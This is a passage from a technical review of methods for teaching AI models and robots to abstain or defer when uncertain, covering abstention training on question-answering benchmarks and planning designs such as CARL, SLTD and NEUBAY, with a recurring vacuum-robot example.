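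| | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Arm A | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Arm B | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Arm C | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Arm D | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
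| Confidence filter | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

All four arms made far fewer mistakes than the untrained model, and not just because they answered fewer questions. Random abstention would have left 42.9% of the remaining TriviaQA answers wrong, but in the four arms only 22% to 31% were wrong. Terven and colleagues couldn't establish that any of the changes between arms helped. Larger groups (B against A) raised the average score by 0.8 points and showing all three thresholds (C against B) raised it by 1.0, but both intervals include zero.

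The comparison of C with D is the most relevant here because it isolates the effect of making the reward depend on the stated cost. C scored 3.6 points higher on average, with a 99% interval from −2.2 to 8.4. It scored 5.1 and 7.5 points higher with two seeds and 1.9 lower with the third. Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't show that C adapted better to the stated cost, since C answered much less often than D at every threshold.

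The changes in answering rate test adaptation more directly. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, C's answering rate on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 percentage points and D's by 2.2. D's reward never depended on the stated threshold, so varying the reward can't explain its response. In a further test on the same 200 trivia questions at six thresholds, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 reduced C's answering rate from 29.8% to 24.5% and D's from 46.3% to 43.0%. The same increase reduced the trained selector's rate from 45.7% to 1.3%. Both arms had learned which questions to avoid, but their strictness barely changed with the stated threshold.

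#### How the cost can drop out of training

Terven and colleagues point to a property of their training method that may contribute to this. The method judges each sampled reply against the average of the other replies in its group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − the mean reward of the other replies.

Suppose the model answers the same question eight times and gets it right three times. At τ = 0.6, correct replies receive 0.4 and wrong ones −0.6, so each correct reply has an advantage of 0.71. At τ = 0.9, they receive 0.1 and −0.9, and the advantage is still 0.71. Raising τ lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. τ affects training directly only if the group contains both answers and abstentions. If one of the wrong answers had been an abstention, the abstention's advantage would be 0.17 at τ = 0.6 and 0.47 at τ = 0.9.

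The same cancellation could affect a pessimistic objective. If an ensemble is equally uncertain about all eight replies to an unfamiliar prompt, the penalty lowers each reply's reward by the same amount, and the policy learns nothing from it about deferring. The penalty matters only if at least one reply defers or the ensemble is less uncertain about some replies than others. This may be one reason Kang and colleagues' policies learned to abstain, since they already abstained often before reinforcement learning began. Terven and colleagues started from the original model, without first preparing it to abstain.

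The incentive to adapt can also be weak. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with the penalty λ drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with λ, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than this model. A policy that ignores the stated penalty has the same training objective as one trained with a constant 3.6, so it can do well with a single level of caution.

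The published scores suggest that a policy would gain little by adapting. Across the five penalties, the model trained with λ = 2 averages 0.654 points per problem. Using the best of the five models for each penalty would raise the average to 0.685, about 5% more. Training therefore gave the policy limited incentive to adjust to the penalty, even when the prompt stated it. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also produced a model that didn't adapt to a threshold in its prompt.

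These results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach a model to respond to penalties. Terven and colleagues had a small training budget and halved the number of questions to save time. *TruthRL* (2026), which they discuss, reports gains from a reward that scores correct answers, abstentions and mistakes separately, though it used different data and a different way of checking answers.

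### Letting another model check the answer

In Terven and colleagues' study, the clearest gain came from leaving the answering model unchanged. The original Qwen3-14B wrote a best guess for every question, and a separate check decided whether to show it. The simpler check, the confidence filter, asked the original model whether the guess was true and used 500 questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. The other check, the trained selector, was a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights, trained on 8,000 guesses to predict which were right. Both checks showed a guess only if its estimated chance of being correct exceeded τ.

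On TriviaQA, averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and its share of wrong answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. It scored 1.8 points per 100 questions higher than the filter (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6), and it scored higher with all three seeds. At the 0.65 threshold, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector was more accurate. At 0.85, the filter answered two questions out of 2,000 while the selector answered 20.9%, so nearly all the extra answers came from the stricter threshold.

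Automatic grading was a weakness throughout because it accepted only exact matches with a listed answer. One person reviewed 62 responses that had been marked wrong and found that 40 were right. The sample wasn't representative, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

This selector responds to the stated penalty because the system compares a new estimate with the threshold every time. The model that writes the answers doesn't have to learn when to withhold an answer.

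### Does learned abstention transfer?

Mohamadi and colleagues provide the best evidence for transfer. They trained a small model on short medical questions from MedMCQA, typically 11 words long, then tested it on MedQA, whose questions are patient descriptions, typically 114 words long. They scored it in points per 100 questions, using the penalty from training.

| λ | Familiar format: answered | Accuracy when answering | Score | New format: answered | Accuracy when answering | Score |
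|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | +10.0 | 75.6% | 56.6% | +10.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | +5.6 | 26.0% | 72.8% | +4.8 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | +1.6 | 5.6% | 85.7% | +0.8 |

In each row, the model still did better on the new questions than it would have by always abstaining. It also still chose sensible questions to decline. The unpenalised model got 52.5% of all the MedQA questions right, but only 36.0% of those that the λ = 1 model usually declined. Abstention can therefore carry over to a new format, but these results don't show that unfamiliarity makes a model more careful, because the λ = 1 and λ = 2 models answered more often in the new format, and slightly less accurately.

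Terven and colleagues' results on NQ-Open are the strongest evidence on the other side. The selector scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. At τ = 0.65, 45.7% of its answers were wrong, compared with a break-even rate of 35%. At τ = 0.85, 33.8% were wrong, compared with a break-even rate of 15%. It still ranked answers fairly well. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it rated the correct one higher 79% of the time, compared with 85% on TriviaQA. But the probabilities it assigned, which the researchers had adjusted using trivia questions, were too high on NQ-Open. The shortfall is not certain, because the interval for the score includes zero after the partial correction of the grading.

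The arms trained by reinforcement learning became more careful on NQ-Open, but not careful enough. C answered 27.6% of the trivia questions and only 10.0% of the search questions, yet the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 22.1% to 48.5%. Someone who counted only abstentions would have concluded that its caution transferred well.

Much of the contrast between the two studies may be due to how much the difficulty changed between question sets. The medical model without a penalty was right about half the time on both sets, so the habits it learned on one were about strict enough for the other. Qwen3-14B found the search questions much harder than the trivia, so it needed to be much more cautious. The medical training also used 25,600 questions, about 50 times as many as each arm of Terven and colleagues' study. Neither study tested a change as large as moving from medicine to law,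 or from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

### Not knowing the answer and not knowing what people value

In all of the abstention experiments, the researchers fixed the reward in advance. The model might fail to name the winner of a 1911 election, but it was clear that the right name was good and a wrong name bad. When a policy is trained under reward uncertainty, by contrast, the available feedback doesn't establish which outcome people want.

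| | Feedback shows what people want | Feedback leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the facts | Naming the capital of France | Deleting old drafts from a shared folder |
| The model lacks the facts | Giving an obscure singer's year of birth | Recommending a little-studied treatment to a patient whose priorities are unclear |

Abstention training covers uncertainty about facts, the left-hand column. In the shared folder case, the model may know exactly which files are old and what deleting them would do. It then has no factual question to be unsure about, so a habit of saying "I don't know" about obscure singers may never come into play. Looking up a missing fact wouldn't help either, because only the folder's owner can say whether the drafts matter.

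Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about reward can overlap. A reward model that scores biographies may be uncertain how to score a claim because it doesn't know whether the claim is true. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward models dealt with this kind of uncertainty, so their results connect the two bodies of research. The missing-information questions in AbstentionBench come closer to uncertainty about what people want when the missing detail is the user's goal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining such questions and explaining what is missing.

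Learning when to abstain from factual questions is probably easier than learning to be cautious where feedback is missing. A pretrained model can already partly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Before any training on the task, Qwen3-14B's own judgement of whether a trivia answer was true ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 78% of the time. Training then gives feedback on every answer. A policy trained on pessimistic scores has no comparable information about where the gaps in the feedback are. If a model has trouble adjusting its caution to a new set of factual questions, we should expect it to have at least as much trouble when the gap is in the feedback.

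Language models' training data gives a reason to be less pessimistic. It includes a lot of text about what people want and where they disagree, so the models may recognise a contested request without any information about the reward models' training data. Banerjee and colleagues relied on this ability when they asked language models to predict how widely people's scores for a text would vary. But disagreement among people isn't the same as a lack of data. More feedback on a poem would measure people's disagreement more precisely, but a single answer from the folder's owner would settle what to do with the drafts.

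The findings about training carry over to reward uncertainty more readily than the abstention rates do. A penalty shared by every sampled reply cancels out whether it comes from a stated threshold or from an ensemble's disagreement, so a policy can settle on one level of caution either way. The success on MedQA carries over less well because it depended on how well the model could judge its own medical knowledge. A direct test would use easy factual questions and vary only how well the feedback covers people's wishes. If a model trained to abstain on trivia also asked more often about deleting drafts when the reward models disagreed, its caution would have transferred from facts to values.

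## Choosing a design that makes caution depend on the state

Pessimistic training alone may leave a policy with a single level of caution, so developers who want caution to depend on the state have to design for it. They can keep estimating uncertainty after deployment, give the policy that estimate as an input, train the policy to learn from its own history, or train it to defer in many kinds of unfamiliar situations.

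Suppose the vacuum robot finds a sheepskin on the floor. Four of its five reward models treat it as carpet and score vacuuming it at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the fifth scores vacuuming it at −0.9. All five score calling the owner at 0.25. With λ = 1, vacuuming has a pessimistic score of −0.21, so the re-planned action is to call the owner. The design determines what the deployed robot needs in order to choose that action.

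### Keeping the ensemble at deployment

The most direct option is to run the ensemble in every new state and choose the action from its predictions. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, do this with a method called CARL. It starts in practice environments where accidents do no harm. There, an ensemble of networks learns to predict what the agent's actions will lead to. Another can learn to predict *catastrophic states*, such as a car touching the edge of the road. In a new environment, CARL repeats these steps:

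1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence many times with the ensemble. The outcomes vary more when the networks disagree.
3. Give each sequence a cautious score.
4. Refine the best sequences, then carry out the first action of the winner.
5. Add the result to the data and continue training the networks.

Zhang and colleagues tested two cautious scoring rules. "CARL (Reward)" averages the worst half of the predicted rewards, much like CVaR. For the sheepskin, the three lowest scores average 0.2, so the robot would call, though only just. "CARL (State)" takes the average predicted reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe.

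In one test, the researchers trained a simulated car to turn a corner with car widths from 0.05 to 0.1, then tested it with widths up to 0.2. At 0.2, CARL (State) was the only method that could complete the turn, and the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. The researchers also compared planning with and without the penalty for a car 0.15 wide, using the same network weights. The car drove slowly and took a wide turn with the penalty, but clipped the corner without it. Because the weights were the same, the difference in caution came entirely from how the agent chose its actions at deployment.

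CARL (Reward), which averages the worst rewards, was less reliable. When one front foot of a simulated running robot stopped working, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400, ordinary planning nearly 1,200 and CARL (Reward) 750. In a task where a robotic hand rotates two balls, CARL (Reward) dropped them more often than ordinary planning. Both versions of CARL delayed the fall when balancing a very long pole, but nearly every method still failed in every episode.

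CARL (State) was given labels that marked catastrophic states during practice. A household robot would need similar labels for damage to the owner's belongings, and it has none for the sheepskin. CARL (State)'s penalty also uses the ensemble's average prediction, so ten networks that each give a 50% chance of catastrophe produce the same penalty as five that are certain of it and five that rule it out. The uncertainty in these experiments was about movement and accidents, and the agent had nobody to ask.

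#### Deciding when to hand over

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, study when a fixed treatment policy should hand a decision to a clinician. Their method, SLTD, uses records from the new hospital to sample K models of how patients there respond to treatment. In each model, it compares the long-term value of following the policy now with the value of deferring now. It defers when

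P(V_act < V_defer − c) > τ,

where c is the cost of a deferral and τ is a threshold. Both values allow for later deferrals.

If the robot applied this rule to its five reward models, only one would score calling about the sheepskin above vacuuming it, so the probability would be 0.2. The robot would call only if τ were below 0.2, even if calling carried no penalty. The rule depends only on how many models score calling higher, whereas the mean minus the spread also depends on how low the fifth model scores vacuuming. Developers who worry about rare but serious harm would need a very low τ or a different rule.

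Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on an artificial task, a diabetes simulator and records of patients with HIV. The table gives the value each approach achieved (higher is better).

| | Policy alone | Expert alone | SLTD | SLTD with K = 1 | Decisions SLTD deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 40% |
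| HIV, first case study | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 34% |
| HIV, second case study | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 46% |

SLTD did better than the expert while deferring about half the time or less, although in the first HIV study the difference is within the margin of error. The K = 1 column gives results for a version that used a single model of the patients and so ignored epistemic uncertainty. This made almost no difference in the artificial task or the simulator, but a large one in the HIV data. In the one diabetes episode examined, epistemic uncertainty accounted for only 1% of the variance in the outcome. Much of SLTD's success in the first two tasks therefore came from predicting how conditions would change, and only the HIV results support keeping an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

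The artificial task also shows the value of looking ahead. A version of SLTD that used only the immediate reward deferred once it reached the harmful state, while the full version deferred in the states that led there.

#### What it costs to run

With three possible actions and five reward models, the robot needs 15 evaluations per decision, which is probably manageable. Planning several steps ahead takes far more computation. If a planner like CARL's simulated 200 sequences of 20 steps, 20 times each, it would need 80,000 predictions before any refinement. The discrete version of SLTD avoids this by computing in advance whether to defer at every state and time. But SLTD needs records from the new site first, so it can't protect the first patients there.

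The acceptable delay depends on the task. The intervals were four to six months in the HIV data and 15 minutes in the diabetes data, which leaves plenty of time for computation, but a walking robot has only a fraction of a second. For language models, a single trained checker such as the answer selector can make a new estimate for every case with less computation.

This design can't correct an estimator failure, such as a fifth reward model that also took the sheepskin for carpet.

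### Giving the policy a measure of uncertainty

A policy can respond to uncertainty without searching over actions if it receives the state along with either the ensemble's measured disagreement or a chosen level of pessimism.

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a level of pessimism. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed set of recorded experience. For a state s, an action a and a level δ between 0 and 1, their network estimates

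Q(s, a, δ) = the largest q for which P(Q*(s, a) ≥ q) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Q* is the long-run reward the agent could get after taking the action. With δ = 0.05, for example, the true value should be at least as high as the estimate with 95% probability. A lower δ therefore means more pessimism.

In the simplest version of the method, training lowers the estimate by about

α · √(log(1/δ) / n(s, a)),

where n(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state and α is a fixed weight. With α = 1 and δ = 0.01, the reduction is 0.21 for an action that appears 100 times and 2.1 for one that appears once. With δ = 0.5, the reductions are 0.08 and 0.83. So a low δ discourages every action somewhat and rarely tried actions strongly.

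During training, the method draws δ at random from the whole range, so a single network learns every level of pessimism. At deployment, it chooses δ by checking which level's predictions are most consistent with the rewards the agent receives. Training takes about as much compute as training an ensemble, but each decision at deployment uses only one network.

On 17 Atari games, Hong and colleagues compared adjusting δ with keeping it fixed, scaling scores so that a standard agent gets 100. On two of the three recorded datasets, adjusting δ brought small and uncertain gains, from 56.2 to 59.1 and from 105.9 to 110.1. On the third, which came from early and therefore poor play, it raised the score from 64.7 to 77.8.

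In a small grid world with lava, the agent had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction during training and a 15% chance in the test. A standard pessimistic method stayed on its long, safe route when its penalty was high. The adjustable agent became less cautious over ten test runs and found the shorter route. Neither experiment tested whether the agent would become more cautious if the test environment were more dangerous than the training one.

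The vacuum robot can't adjust δ this way because it doesn't receive rewards at deployment. Its owner could set a low δ by hand, perhaps after moving house, but the robot's response to the sheepskin would still depend on whether its network had learned to treat such an object as one covered by little data. To respond to the reward models' disagreement about this particular object, the robot would have to run those models and pass the result to the policy.

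#### Why training must include high values of the input

Suppose the spread of the scores for vacuuming stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 in training, and the robot never had a reason to call. The spread for the sheepskin is 0.71. Nothing in training determined how the policy should react to such a high number, so adding the input only moves the problem of novelty from the image to the number.

A level such as δ partly avoids this because it always lies between 0 and 1, and training covers that whole range. Disagreement has no upper limit, but developers could convert it to a percentile of the values in training. Disagreement on the sheepskin would then be entered as 100%, a value that occurred in training. This helps only if calling was the best action for the training floors near the top of the scale.

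The number must also vary independently of the image. If a cork floor always comes with the same disagreement, the policy can learn the right response to cork and ignore the number. Developers could prevent this by fitting several ensembles, each on clips that leave out a different type of floor. The same cork floor would then have low disagreement under most ensembles and high disagreement under the one fitted without cork.

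Suppose cork is equally likely to be covered by the clips or left out. Vacuuming scores 0.5 if the clips cover it and −0.21 if they don't, while calling scores 0.25 either way. Always vacuuming therefore averages 0.145, less than always calling, but a policy that uses the number to vacuum only when cork is covered averages 0.375. A visual cue such as a red border can't replace the number, because the image is the same in both cases. This proposal is untested, but it addresses a known weakness. The sphere-visiting agents and the language models given a stated threshold also had a useful input and largely failed to act on it.

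### Letting the policy learn from its own history

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, whose clothing-guessing task appeared earlier, extended the idea to uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data, and call the result an *epistemic POMDP*. The robot's camera may show the whole room but not whether sheepskins may be vacuumed in this home, which the robot can learn from the owner's reaction to a first attempt. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) conclude that the best policy must depend on everything the agent has experienced since deployment, not only on the current state.

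The objective is to maximise

E over m ~ P(m | D) of [J(π, m)],

where D is the recorded data, m is a world that fits the data, and J(π, m) is the policy's return in that world. The objective is an average over possible worlds, with no penalty for disagreement between them. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues approximates it with an ensemble of value estimates and a policy that takes in a belief about which estimate is most accurate.

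*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. Its method, NEUBAY, fits 100 world models to the recorded data, each predicting the next state and the reward. It picks one model for each practice run and uses it throughout. A policy with memory acts in that imagined world, and because each run may use a different model, the policy benefits from inferring which world it is in.

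In a simple example, a machine has two arms. The data show that one arm gives a reward half the time but contain nothing about the other. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the unseen arm as for the known one. An agent with a big enough uncertainty penalty chooses the known arm for all 100 pulls. NEUBAY's agent briefly tries the unseen arm, then commits to whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the penalised agent when the unseen arm is worse and clearly more when it is better.

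The researchers also tested simulated robots. The table gives average scores for NEUBAY, a version without memory and two versions with an uncertainty penalty.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | No memory | Light penalty (λ = 0.2) | Heavy penalty (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 42.5 |
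| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

Memory was essential in the mazes. Elsewhere it made a modest difference, and in one case it hurt performance. The best pessimistic method scored 83.6 and 73.3 on the two walking and running benchmarks, so dropping pessimism was competitive but not better on average. NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and it beat the earlier algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues on 10 of the 11 datasets for which both have published scores. Choosing the penalty for each dataset sometimes helped a great deal, raising the score on one hopping task from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment. This is common practice for benchmarks, but a robot's makers couldn't run such tests in every home.

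#### Adapting is different from being careful at first

The agent with two arms learns about the unknown arm by pulling it. With a sheepskin, that could mean ruining it. Suppose the robot will pass the sheepskin 100 times. With probability 0.9, vacuuming is harmless and gains 0.1 each time. Otherwise, the first attempt causes damage worth 50, and the robot leaves the sheepskin alone from then on. Trying has an expected gain of

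0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4,

so an agent that maximises its average return will try. Asking first gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus the cost of the call, because the owner's answer prevents the damage. The agent would therefore call if that cost were below 5. To learn this, it needs practice runs in which calling is possible and the owner's answer depends on which imagined world it is in.

The history must also contain some evidence about what the owner wants. If the robot receives no rewards and never hears from the owner, it can learn nothing about the sheepskin from its memory. It then acts on the average of its five reward models, which is 0.5 for vacuuming and 0.25 for calling, so it vacuums.

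NEUBAY is also limited as a source of caution because it ends each imagined run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recorded data. This stops the policy from learning from unreliable predictions, but also from practicing beyond that point. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety matters most. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that policies that will keep improving through interaction should preserve some flexibility instead of removing uncertainty to gain immediate robustness. That makes sense if early mistakes do little harm, but if the policy is handling an antique sheepskin, the owner would probably prefer robustness from the first day.

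An agent with memory need not be bold. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that networks with memory, trained across many prediction and bandit tasks, came to behave like agents that maximise their average return. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that such agents are neutral about ambiguity, since they act in a new situation as if they knew the odds. Their method for making such agents sensitive to ambiguity might produce a robot that starts out cautious and becomes less so as it gathers evidence, though they have tested it only on simple decisions.

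The deployed system needs little compute because it is a single network with memory. Most of the compute goes into training. On one of the running tasks, Ni and colleagues needed about 6 hours per random seed to train the world models and 4.4 hours to train the policy.

### Training deferral on artificial novelty

If the deployed robot can run only one small network and gets no useful feedback, its caution has to be trained into the weights before deployment. Developers can try to do this by deliberately creating gaps in what the reward models learn.

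Suppose they have 40 kinds of floor covering and household object. They fit the reward models to clips of 20 kinds, then train the policy on those 20 and 15 others, with pessimistic scores and the option to call. They keep the last 5 kinds out of both training sets for the final test. Because calling has a fixed score, no human has to answer calls during training. If the sheepskin is one of the 5 test kinds, the result shows whether the robot can recognise a gap it has never practised on.

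Each kind has to stay in the same group throughout. Alternating between ensembles with and without cork, as in the earlier proposal, would harm a policy that can't see the disagreement. The policy would learn that vacuuming cork scores 0.145 on average, so it would call about cork floors in every home, including those where cork was well covered.

With fixed groups, the policy can do equally well in training by memorising the 15 uncertain kinds and vacuuming everything else, or by memorising the 20 known kinds and calling about everything else. Only the second rule makes it call about the sheepskin. A careful default would help, and adding more uncertain kinds makes the first rule harder to memorise. If the developers create novelty artificially, for example by pasting strange textures onto floors, they should vary the method, or the policy may learn to detect the editing.

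No study has tested this procedure for reward uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with CARL. One trained a policy against an adversary that pushed the robot or disturbed its motors. Even with 20 times as many practice episodes as CARL, this policy fell behind in the environments furthest from training. On the running robot with the broken foot, it scored nearly 1,200, about the same as ordinary planning, but had an accident in every episode. Another method trained a policy to adapt quickly across varied environments. It had 1,500 times as many episodes as CARL and still did poorly on pole balancing.

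These policies couldn't ask for help, so their results don't show how well a policy could learn to defer. The results suggest that practice with one kind of disturbance may not teach a policy to avoid other kinds of accidents. CARL instead used varied practice to train its predictive models, and it planned its actions anew in each new environment. Developers who can run an ensemble at deployment may therefore benefit more from using varied training to improve the ensemble than from relying on a stored policy. However, most of the tests only extended a familiar quantity, such as car width or pole length, and a sheepskin is a bigger change for a robot that has seen only hard floors.

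### Fitting the design to the constraints

Developers can combine designs to reduce computation. A small policy could steer the robot, with the reward models run only before the robot crosses onto a different surface or does something it can't undo. This fixed trigger doesn't depend on the policy detecting that the sheepskin is unfamiliar. If the owner doesn't answer, the robot needs a safe alternative, such as going round. A car in the middle of a turn can't wait for an answer, so it has to slow down or take a wider path.

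The table assumes that the ensemble disagrees where the feedback leaves the right action open.

| Computing available | Time to decide | Overseer | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble and search | Seconds or longer | Can answer, or a safe fallback exists | Keep the ensemble and re-plan in every state |
| Ensemble without search | A fraction of a second | Can answer, or a safe fallback exists | Give the policy the measured disagreement |
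| Ensemble on a remote server | Fast for routine actions, slower for risky ones | Answers after a delay | Run the ensemble only before actions that can't be undone |
| One network | A fraction of a second | Can set the level of caution in advance but can't answer | Give the policy a level of pessimism and a safe fallback |
| One network with memory | A fraction of a second | Reacts after the robot has acted, and early mistakes are cheap | Let the policy learn from its history |
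| One network | A fraction of a second | Can answer but gives no other feedback | Train deferral on many kinds of novelty and test it on others |
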